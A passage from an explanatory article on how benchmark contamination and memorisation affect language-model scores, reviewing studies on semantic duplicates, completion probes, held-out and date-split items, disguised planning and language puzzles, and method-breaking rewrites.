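Spiesberger and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a more realistic number of duplicates per item. In the MBPP search, 40 per cent of the sampled pairs from the closest 0.1 per cent of the corpus were duplicates, which suggests that about 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in every 10,000, training examples duplicate any given item. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 MuSR items in one half. They fine-tuned three models on the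 result and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples. The table gives the difference in accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Items with duplicates in the mixture | Items without |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 points | +11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 points | +9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 points | +11.4 points |

All six differences are statistically significant, but Olmo's gain on the items without duplicates is the least certain. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the comparison copy's score fell from 57.4 to 51.0 per cent. The duplication rate is also less realistic than it sounds, because it comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's corpus. They also duplicated 125 items at once, so one training example in twenty was a MuSR-style story. The experiment measures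 how much such contamination could affect a score, but not how much it has inflated any published MuSR result.

Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The table is good evidence that the gain reaches unseen items. The evidence that it doesn't reach related benchmarks depends on the control benchmarks, which the researchers admit are weak. Their control for MuSR was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28 per cent when guessing would give about 24. Its score stayed flat, but a modest improvement is unlikely to show up on a test the model can barely do. The control for ZebraLogic's logic puzzles was a set of science questions.

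The results also varied between benchmarks. Semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than 8 points. On MBPP, the duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 per cent. The model seems to have learned something about programming from the MBPP duplicates.

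The MuSR result matters for anyone testing for contamination by keeping part of a benchmark secret. If duplicates of the public half raise scores on the secret half nearly as much as scores on the public half, comparing the two will reveal little or nothing about contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting results on a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

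### Getting a model to recite

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, but they can look for traces of it in the model's output. In a completion probe, they give the model the beginning of a question and compare its continuation with the real ending. A question usually has many sensible endings, so a model that reproduces a long ending exactly has almost certainly seen the question.

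Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this probe on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models using MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 competition problems. One problem asks how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Given only "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size, completed the same opening as a different question about divisors.

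When given only the first 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6 per cent. Llama's figures were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. To check that Qwen wasn't just better at guessing how mathematics problems end, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LiveMathBench problems newer than the model. Qwen completed none of them exactly and answered 2 per cent correctly.

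Both comparisons are necessary because some endings are easy to guess. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 80 per cent of each problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition held after Qwen2.5 came out. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5 of the 30 problems exactly, and Llama completed 3. Older problems are also not necessarily familiar to a model. When given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MinervaMath, an older benchmark, Qwen completed only 0.4 per cent of them exactly.

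Such contamination can mislead researchers about training methods as well as models. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when they rewarded its answers at random during training. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect, then repeated the experiment on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no corpus could have contained. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement on those problems. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. This is plausible, but long arithmetic calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, and part of the original gain came from the model learning the expected answer format.

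Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, although Wu and colleagues report similar results for its successor, Qwen3. For newer models, the most important audit is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in twelve public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original fix and much of the discussion around it are public.

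A plain completion probe works less well on a chatbot, which may respond to half a question by asking for the rest. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each task for up to fifteen turns. GPT-5 could see the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much specific information each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed that information in its questions.

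All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote out the fix for one bug after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from the changed file word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to give details of the description and the exact lines that changed. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recite, so the audit shows that the benchmark had leaked but not how much the leak raised scores.

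OpenAI also examined 138 tasks that its o3 model could not solve reliably, and found a different sign of leakage. Of these tasks, 82 (59.4 per cent) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. The flawed tasks made up about a sixth of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

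Success on a task like that is itself suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only. The model wrote in its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working, that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. It had apparently learned about the fix from the release notes. Knowing release notes is ordinary expertise for most purposes, but here it revealed what the hidden tests required.

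OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probe found fewer and milder cases there, and no complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

A successful probe is strong evidence that a model has seen an item, but an unsuccessful one is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. It could also learn how to solve an item from a semantic duplicate without ever seeing the item's original wording.

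### Writing a matching set of new items

A more direct way to check whether familiarity is inflating a score is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score drops. It is difficult to make the new questions equally hard, though, and a drop could also mean that they are harder.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduces GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems built to match GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. People wrote the problems without help from any language model, and the researchers carefully matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. In fifteen minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new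 ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families scored lower at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops (rank correlation about 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time showed almost no drop, and Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems despite a drop of 6 per cent.

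These results are dated, since all the models are from mid-2024 or earlier and school arithmetic no longer challenges the best systems. But they still give a reason not to treat contamination as all or nothing, because a model that has seen a question may also be able to solve it without that help. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. They thought the company was unlikely to have filtered the data for its largest model alone, and that the model had more likely seen GSM8k but could solve such problems anyway.

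### Splitting items by date

Writing a matched set takes a lot of work, so researchers often compare a model's results on items published before its training data ends with its results on items published afterwards. Competitions are convenient for this because they produce a new set every year in the same style. In their study of Qwen2.5, Wu and colleagues used the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025. When shown 60 per cent of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 exactly and none of those from 2025.

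Whether a question is new has to be checked again for each model. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but a model released in late 2026 could easily have trained on it. The current FrontierMath Erdős benchmark uses problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open, so this check has to be done problem by problem. Epoch AI lists solutions found elsewhere, partly because a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which settled many of the benchmark's problems. Models trained before then could not have recalled a solution from that release, but later models may have seen the proofs, so they need separate scores for problems solved before and after their training data ends.

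The questions' difficulty can also change from year to year. To estimate that change, researchers can run an older model that can't have seen either set. Suppose a new model scores 80 per cent on the old items and 65 per cent on the new ones, while the older model scores 40 and 32 per cent. The older model's 8-point gap can't come from a leak, so it probably reflects harder items. Subtracting it from the new model's 15-point gap leaves about 7 points to attribute to a leak. This estimate is rough, because harder items may lower a strong model's score and a weak model's score by different amounts. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check with two models that predate GSM8k and found little difference between the sets, though models that old could solve few problems from either.

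### Items that the developer has not seen

Private questions avoid the problem of dates, as long as the company whose model is being tested has no access to them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and received part of it, while Epoch AI withheld the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports scores for the two parts separately. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of those and 55 per cent of the 20 that OpenAI did not have.

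| Tier 4 problems | Solved | Not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had access | 7 | 21 | 28 |
| Held out by Epoch AI | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 18 | 30 | 48 |

If a leak had raised the score, the model should have done better on the problems that OpenAI had. It did much worse. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if access made no difference. The test treats the 18 solved problems as a random draw from the 48 and calculates the chance that exactly *k* of them come from the held-out 20:

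P(*k*) = C(20, *k*) × C(28, 18 − *k*) ÷ C(48, 18),

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things from *n*. On average, 7.5 of the solved problems would be held-out ones. The chance of 11 or more is 0.035. Splits at least as unlikely in the other direction, with 4 or fewer, add another 0.033. The p-value is therefore about 0.07, short of the usual threshold of 0.05, and Epoch AI likewise reports that the difference is not significant.

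Two earlier models also did better on the held-out problems, the ones OpenAI didn't have. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 10 of the 20 that it didn't (p is about 0.03 on the same test). GPT-5 Pro had solved eight problems across two runs, five of them held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The three models' results are not independent, because related models tend to solve the same problems. Most likely, the held-out problems happened to be easier for these models. Results for another company's models on the same split would help to settle this, since other companies had neither set.

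The comparison shows no sign of a leak, but it could easily have missed one. With so few problems, a 30-point gap was not significant, so a leak that raised the score by 30 points might have gone undetected. If the held-out problems were easier, that could also have hidden a smaller leak. In Tiers 1 to 3, the gap was in the direction a leak would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (about 123 of 237) and 42 per cent of the others (22 of 53), but with samples this small, a gap of that size could easily be chance. OpenAI had the text of all these problems, so this comparison could detect only a leak of solutions.

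The scores also predate June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected twelve of the original fifty Tier 4 problems and removed seven others. If the faulty problems were mostly among the 28 that OpenAI had, they would account for some of the gap. The errors could also be used to test for a leak. If a model repeatedly gave the old answer key's wrong answers, that would be hard to explain without one. Comparing scores on the problems OpenAI had and those it didn't is no longer much use for the newest models, because Tier 4 is saturated.

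### New questions with old methods

Even a held-out problem can have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. According to Epoch AI's preliminary analysis, it appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was legitimate because FrontierMath's rules allow models to look up papers. A search for leaked questions would not have found the shortcut.

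In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied what models take from their training data when they answer something new, by trying to trace answers back to individual documents. They used two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as the slope of the line through two points.

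The ideal experiment would remove one document from the corpus, train the model again and see how its answer changed. Nobody can afford to do that millions of times, so Ruis and colleagues estimated the result with an influence function:

influence of document *x* = −∇*f*(θ)<sup>T</sup> **H**<sup>−1</sup> ∇*L*(*x*, θ).

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, and *L*(*x*, θ) is its error in predicting the document. The gradient ∇*L* shows how small changes in θ affect that error. The matrix **H** describes how sharply the total training error curves, which determines how far a little extra weight on one document would move θ. The function *f* measures how well the model predicts the answer, so its gradient converts that movement into a change in the answer's probability. The researchers ranked 5 million documents this way for every question.

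The models drew on different kinds of document for factual and mathematical questions. For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions but only 7.4 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. Ruis and colleagues did find documents in the sample with answers to individual steps for 13 of the smaller model's 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents ranked too low to have much influence.

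The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to contain worked procedures. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included code or formulas for calculating a slope. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. This was mostly not true of factual questions, since a page about Mount Everest doesn't help a model answer when a library opened.

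Ruis and colleagues examined only 5 million documents, a small sample of the corpus, and acknowledge that it may have missed rarer, more influential ones. They also ignored the later stages of training. The tasks were elementary, the models already handled them well, and both models date from 2024, so the finding may not apply to a current model working on a research problem. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that training small models on sequences generated by explicit algorithms improved particular kinds of algorithmic reasoning, which is at least consistent with the idea that practice with procedures builds a transferable skill.

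A model can't recall a question it has never seen, but it may still recall the method that solves it. Someone who knows Fermat's little theorem can quickly answer that the remainder when 5<sup>112</sup> is divided by 113 is 1, even if they have never seen that question.

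## Rewriting questions so that recall no longer helps

Researchers can test how much a model depends on recall by rewriting questions so that the reasoning stays the same but recalled material is less useful, then comparing the model's scores on the two versions. The score should stay about the same if the model works out its answers from the question, and drop on the rewritten version if it relies on recall.

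Each rewritten item has an original, so researchers can compare results item by item as well as on average. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 originals and 70 of the rewritten versions. It may have failed 10 rewritten items whose originals it solved and gained none, or failed 25 and gained 15. The score drops by 10 points either way, but a model that gains 15 items is probably varying a good deal by chance. A paired significance test accounts for this variation.

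The table lists five kinds of rewrite, from weakest to strongest, using the earlier question about the remainder when 2<sup>100</sup> is divided by 101.

| Rewrite | What the question becomes | What a solver can still use |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The remainder when 5<sup>112</sup> is divided by 113 | Fermat's little theorem |
| New names and wording | A clerk packs coins into boxes of 101 | The theorem, after translating the story |
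| Disguised vocabulary | The same question with invented words for "divide" and "remainder" | The theorem, after working out what the words mean |
| Another subject | A chemistry question with similar steps: recall a rule, check that it applies, substitute | General habits of working, but not the theorem |
| A change that breaks the method | The remainder when 2<sup>90</sup> is divided by 91 | Very little, because 91 is 7 × 13 and the theorem needs a prime |

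### New numbers and new wording

Changing the numbers is the easiest rewrite because a program can do it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates with variable numbers and found that small changes could cause sharp drops in models' accuracy.

The Decoder's *Researchers identify a "reasoning gap" in large AI models* describes a similar experiment on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. A team at the company Consequent AI wrote the reasoning behind 41.2 per cent of the problems as code that could generate fresh versions. Models' performance on the original and fresh versions differed by 58 to 80 per cent, and the gap grew with difficulty. The team suspected that the models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were solving the easy problems and remembering the hard ones. But changing the numbers can also make a hard problem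 harder, because the numbers in competition problems often work out neatly.

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show how current models perform. The method also has a lasting weakness. *LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that small changes leave a question too similar to examples the model may have seen.

Changing names and wording has the same weakness. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) replaced object names in well-known planning problems with random strings to make models less likely to recall a published plan. For example, "airplane_1" became "air_4f77ec". This may reduce word-for-word recall, but it probably does little about semantic duplicates, which helped models as much as exact copies did in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment.

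### Disguised planning problems

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time. The solver receives the starting arrangement, the goal, and a list of permitted actions with the conditions for each. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues created Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but renames the actions and conditions so that they no longer suggest blocks. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions, because it treats names as arbitrary labels.

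In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave the 2024 model Qwen2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld tasks at five increasing levels of disguise, and a program checked whether each plan worked. Each task's shortest solution was the same length at every level.

| Names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
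| 100% | 40.0% |

With only 40 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the slight rise at the end means little. The overall fall from 27 valid plans to 16 is harder to dismiss. Debnath and colleagues attribute all of it to the loss of meaningful names. The model never refused a task, and its extra failures came from malformed actions and actions whose conditions were not met. Some of these may have been copying mistakes, which are weak evidence about planning ability.

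Newer models perform much better. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, in plain and disguised versions. The disguised version replaced the names of all actions, conditions and objects with random strings. The tasks were also much harder than those in Valmeekam's PlanBench collection. Its Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks, while the new ones have up to 477.

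| Model | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, disguised | Change | 45 Blocksworld tasks, plain | 45 Blocksworld tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% | 34 | 31 |

The older GPT-4.1 solved 20 plain tasks and no disguised ones. Models have improved greatly since then, but unevenly, as Gemini 3 Pro lost about the same share of its score as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the tasks were disguised. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many disguised tasks as Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning conventional planner that solved 234.

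A model can also recognise a disguised domain and use what it already knows about it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, but never recognised the other four. Disguising the tasks lowered its total by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. Recognition therefore doesn't seem to explain why the model did so well on disguised tasks.

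### A language puzzle in disguise

Khouja and colleagues used a more elaborate disguise for 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical problem gives words or phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, and the solver has to work out the language's rules and use them to translate something new. Students don't need to know anything about the language beforehand, but a model may already know a lot about it. GPT-4o correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers had removed the information needed to work it out.

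To disguise a problem, the researchers replaced the language's name with "Language X", removed other clues to its identity, and respelled its words by swapping letters. Random swaps could make a problem unsolvable, so experts wrote separate rules for each problem. They left people's names unchanged, along with any borrowed words a solver might need to recognise.

One of the Turkish problems shows why the rules matter. The Turkish suffix for "without" has four forms, and the last vowel of the word determines which one to use.

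| Form of the suffix | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -siz | *e* and *i* |
| -sız | *a* and *ı* |
| -suz | *o* and *u* |
| -süz | *ö* and *ü* |

The two vowels in each pair have the same lip shape and tongue position, which makes the rule natural. A swap therefore has to move whole pairs, for example by turning *e* and *i* into *o* and *u*. Only 24 of the 40,320 ways to rearrange eight vowels keep the pairs together with each vowel in the same position within its pair.

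The small item below uses the Turkish rule. Among the vowels, *e, i* become *o, u*; *o, u* become *ö, ü*; *ö, ü* become *a, ı*; and *a, ı* become *e, i*. Among the consonants, *v* becomes *s*, *s* becomes *t*, *t* becomes *z*, *z* becomes *n* and *n* becomes *v*.

| English | Turkish | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| house | ev | os |
| without a house | evsiz | ostun |
| dust | toz | zön |
| without dust | tozsuz | zöntün |
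| taste | tat | zez |
| without taste | tatsız | zeztin |
| end | son | töv |
| without end | ? | ? |

The reasoning is the same in both versions. The solver compares the words, finds the suffix, and notices that its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word it attaches to. In Turkish, *son* has the same vowel as *toz*, so the answer is *sonsuz*. In the disguised version, *töv* has the same vowel as *zön*, so the answer is *tövtün*.

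Anyone who speaks Turkish can answer *sonsuz* without looking at the examples, because it is the ordinary word for "endless", but nobody can recall its disguised form, *tövtün*. Some knowledge still helps with the disguised version, because a solver who knows that many languages match the vowels of a suffix to those of the word will find the rule sooner.

### What the language puzzles found

The benchmark has 6,995 questions, made up of the original problems and up to six disguised versions of each. Khouja and colleagues tested 15 model configurations and gave credit only for exact answers. The best models scored about 0.59 on the originals. GPT-5 scored highest on the disguised versions, with 0.48 overall, 0.81 on the easiest problems and about 0.31 on the hardest.

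The researchers also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result across the versions of each question. GPT-5's score fell to 0.29 on this measure. They take this as a sign that its reasoning is brittle, but part of the fall is automatic, because the worst of several varying results is always below their average.

The drop from 0.59 to 0.48 is more likely to come from the models' knowledge of the languages than from memorised answers. Scores also fell on five problems from the 2025 competition that the researchers obtained before they were online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on fell from 0.25 on the originals to 0.20 on the disguised versions, and GPT-4o fell from 0.16 to 0.09. Five problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the models could not have recalled the answers. Knowing a language is ordinary expertise, so the original problems are still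 a fair measure of how well a model handles languages, though a poor measure of how well it reasons.

All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the score of 0.48 says nothing about what current models can do.

### The work that a disguise adds

The main objection to these experiments is that disguising a problem also makes it harder in ways unrelated to recall. A model can easily lose track of unfamiliar symbols or miscopy them. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* kept the names of actions on the grounds that disguising them would test symbol manipulation, not planning in natural language. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote much longer reasoning traces for the disguised planning tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (fragments of text), which may have caused a few of its failures.

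Some disguises use misleading names. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) reports results on a deceptive version of Mystery Blocksworld. A misleading name can lead a solver to choose the wrong action, so a lower score on such a version is even harder to attribute to lost recall.

The best way to measure the added work is to give both versions to people who have nothing relevant to recall. Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and randomly assigned each of them one of six easy problems, either original or disguised. The problems used obscure languages that the participants were unlikely to know. Participants averaged 21.7 per cent on the originals and 16.0 per cent on the disguised versions, so the disguise itself seems to have lowered scores by about 6 percentage points.

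Subtracting those 6 points from the models' drop of 11 leaves 5, but this is not a reliable estimate of the drop due to lost recall. The human estimate has a standard error of about 3, so the true effect could be anything from zero to 12 points. Only half of the participants scored above chance, and those with disguised problems seem to have given up sooner. The six problems were also much easier than most of the benchmark.

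The models' results on the same six problems are not entirely clear either. *LINGOLY-TOO* gives their average drop as 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix. The main text reports a smaller drop for reasoning models, about the same as for people. So on these easy problems, there is no sign that reasoning models lost more than the disguise itself would explain.

Respelling a word to disguise it may also make it harder for a model to process. Common words and word parts usually have their own tokens, but a respelled word may break into unhelpful pieces. To test this, Khouja and colleagues gave Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, the foreign words split into single characters or with a dash between characters.

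| How the model read the words | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| With dashes | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One character at a time | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Neither change helped with the disguised problems, and the researchers concluded that tokenisation alone does not explain the drop. But the figures also support the objection. Breaking up the original words lowered the model's score almost as much as the disguise did, and when both versions were broken up, the drop shrank by at least half. The model may rely on familiar tokens to retrieve its knowledge of a language, in which case this experiment can't separate the two explanations. Aya 23 also answered fewer than one question in ten correctly, so its results may not apply to stronger models.

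Comparing languages gives better evidence of recall. Disguising the spelling lowered scores by an average of 0.59 on the Japanese and Finnish problems and 0.57 on the Italian one, far more than on the benchmark as a whole. Across all the languages, scores fell more for those with more speakers, although the link was clear only at the two hardest levels. This is what one would expect if models were using their knowledge of the languages. If strange spelling were the whole problem, the disguise should lower scores about as much for obscure languages as for well-documented ones.

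Smaller drops in newer models are harder to interpret, because a better model may rely less on familiar names or may handle strange ones better. A small drop still limits how much either lost recall or added work could have mattered, as when Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6 per cent of its planning score. When the drop is as large as DeepSeek-R1's 41 per cent, researchers need a human control or something like the comparison between languages to tell which of the two caused it.

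### The same steps in another subject

Researchers can change which facts a model needs to solve a problem. In *ISOSCI*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) created 144 pairs of science problems. The two problems in a pair come from different subjects and should require the same steps but different facts. In one pair, the physics problem asks for the pressure of a gas, and the chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid. To solve either, a model recalls a formula, substitutes the numbers and calculates. If it solves one problem but fails the other, the researchers infer that it lacked a fact, since it has shown that it can carry out the steps.

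The researchers started with 2,190 problems, mostly from existing benchmarks, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twins for a sample of them. Three language models rated 429 candidate pairs on whether the steps matched, the facts were separate, the difficulty was similar and each problem was complete. The researchers kept 144 of the 217 pairs that passed, to balance the subjects. Two human experts also checked 50 candidates. Where the experts agreed, they accepted 94 per cent of the pairs that the models had accepted.

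Some of the published examples match less closely than this suggests. The pH problem needs a square root and a logarithm, while the gas problem needs only multiplication and division. In another pair, a problem about water in a pipe gives diameters, which the solver has to square, but its twin about a membrane gives the areas directly. Both problems in a third pair use the central limit theorem, so they share the most important piece of knowledge. The answer key for that pair also gives 0.6247 for both problems, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.878.

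Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to study what models gain from reasoning at length. They made five comparisons between a reasoning configuration and a standard one, two of which switched reasoning on and off in the same model. A gain was a problem that the reasoning configuration solved and the standard one did not. Counted across all five comparisons, 69 pairs had at least one gain, and in 63 of them (91 per cent) only one twin improved. The researchers concluded that longer reasoning mostly helps models retrieve facts, because getting better at carrying out the steps should have helped with both twins.

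This conclusion is much too strong. If the standard configuration had already solved one twin, only the other could improve, whatever the cause. One-sided gains are also what chance would produce. If a comparison has *g* gains scattered at random over the 288 problems, the expected number of pairs in which both twins improve is roughly

144 × (*g* ÷ 288)<sup>2</sup>.

The five comparisons had 16, 21, 8, 8 and 22 gains. Chance alone would produce about two pairs in which both twins improved, and about 97 per cent of the pairs would be one-sided. Both twins actually improved in six pairs, so twins shared gains slightly more often than chance predicts.

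The two on-and-off comparisons look especially random. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 problems and lost 20, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. About 23 per cent of responses in the study were unusable, mostly because they exceeded the length limit. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier.

Matched pairs are still useful. A better experiment would give the model the necessary formula for both twins and test it again. If it then solved the twin it had failed, the missing formula was probably why it failed the first time.

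### A change that breaks the method

The strongest rewrite leaves a question looking familiar but makes the familiar method fail. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025) presents two new versions of problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one, so a model that recalls the method without checking whether it applies will get the hard version wrong.

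For the question about remainders, a simple change is to ask for the remainder when 5<sup>112</sup> is divided by 113. Because 113 is prime, Fermat's little theorem still gives 1. A hard change is to ask for the remainder when 2<sup>90</sup> is divided by 91. The question looks the same because the exponent is again one less than the divisor, but 91 is not prime, so the theorem no longer applies. The solver can instead notice that 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, which leaves remainder 1. Then 2<sup>84</sup>, which is (2<sup>12</sup>)<sup>7</sup>, also leaves 1, so 2<sup>90</sup> leaves the same remainder as 2<sup>6</sup>, which is 64.

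The objection about added difficulty applies here too. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the hard changes in *MATH-Perturb* also make the problems somewhat more complex. A model could therefore score lower either because it misapplied an old method or because the new problem was too hard for it.

The wrong answers can help separate these explanations. A solver who misapplies Fermat's theorem to the question about 91 will answer 1, while an arithmetic slip could give almost any remainder. Before running the model, researchers can write down the answer the old method would give to each hard version, then count how often the model gives that answer. If it is far more common than other wrong answers, the model is probably applying the method without checking its conditions.

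A correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model could recall Euler's theorem, which extends Fermat's to divisors that are not prime. The theorem implies that 2<sup>72</sup> leaves remainder 1 on division by 91, and the model would then need only a short calculation to reach 64.

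## Using puzzles that need little knowledge

A benchmark's makers can write questions that need little knowledge, instead of changing existing questions so that knowledge stops helping. If a ten-year-old can understand every question and no book would help her answer any of them, a model trained on most of the web has little advantage over her. How many facts the model knows then can't explain a low or high score.

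The best-known puzzles of this kind are in the ARC-AGI series, named after the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Chollet published the first version in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills.

### Working out a rule from two examples

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of input and output grids. Each grid has up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The same rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In the invented puzzle below, each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell. Models also receive the real grids as numbers.

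```
First example      Second example     Test

2 2 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0          8 8 0 0 0
2 2 0 0 0          0 4 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 5          0 0 0 7 7          0 0 3 3 3
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 7 0          0 0 0 3 0

becomes            becomes            becomes

5 5 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0          ?
5 5 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 4 4
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 4 0
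```

The first example fits many rules. Perhaps the shape on the left takes the colour of the shape on the right, or the upper shape takes the colour of the lower one. The second example rules out both, because its lower-right shape changes colour. Both examples fit another rule, in which a block takes the colour of a single cell and the cell then disappears.

But the test grid has no single cell, so the solver has to find a more general version of the rule. The larger shape takes the colour of the smaller one, and the smaller one disappears. The four 3s therefore become 8s, and the two original 8s vanish.

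A solver needs to know that touching cells of the same colour form an object, that objects have sizes, and that an object can change colour and still be the same object. Psychologists call this kind of understanding core knowledge, which also includes basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things act with a purpose. Ben's textbooks wouldn't help him here, so he and Ana would have to make the same discoveries.

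### Harder grids, then games without instructions

People take about 30 seconds over an ARC-AGI-1 task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The tasks were much harder for computers. In 2020, the winner of a 913-team contest based on them solved about 20 per cent, using a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. Scores rose sharply in 2024, when contestants began training their models further on the examples in each test puzzle and OpenAI introduced models that reasoned at length before answering.

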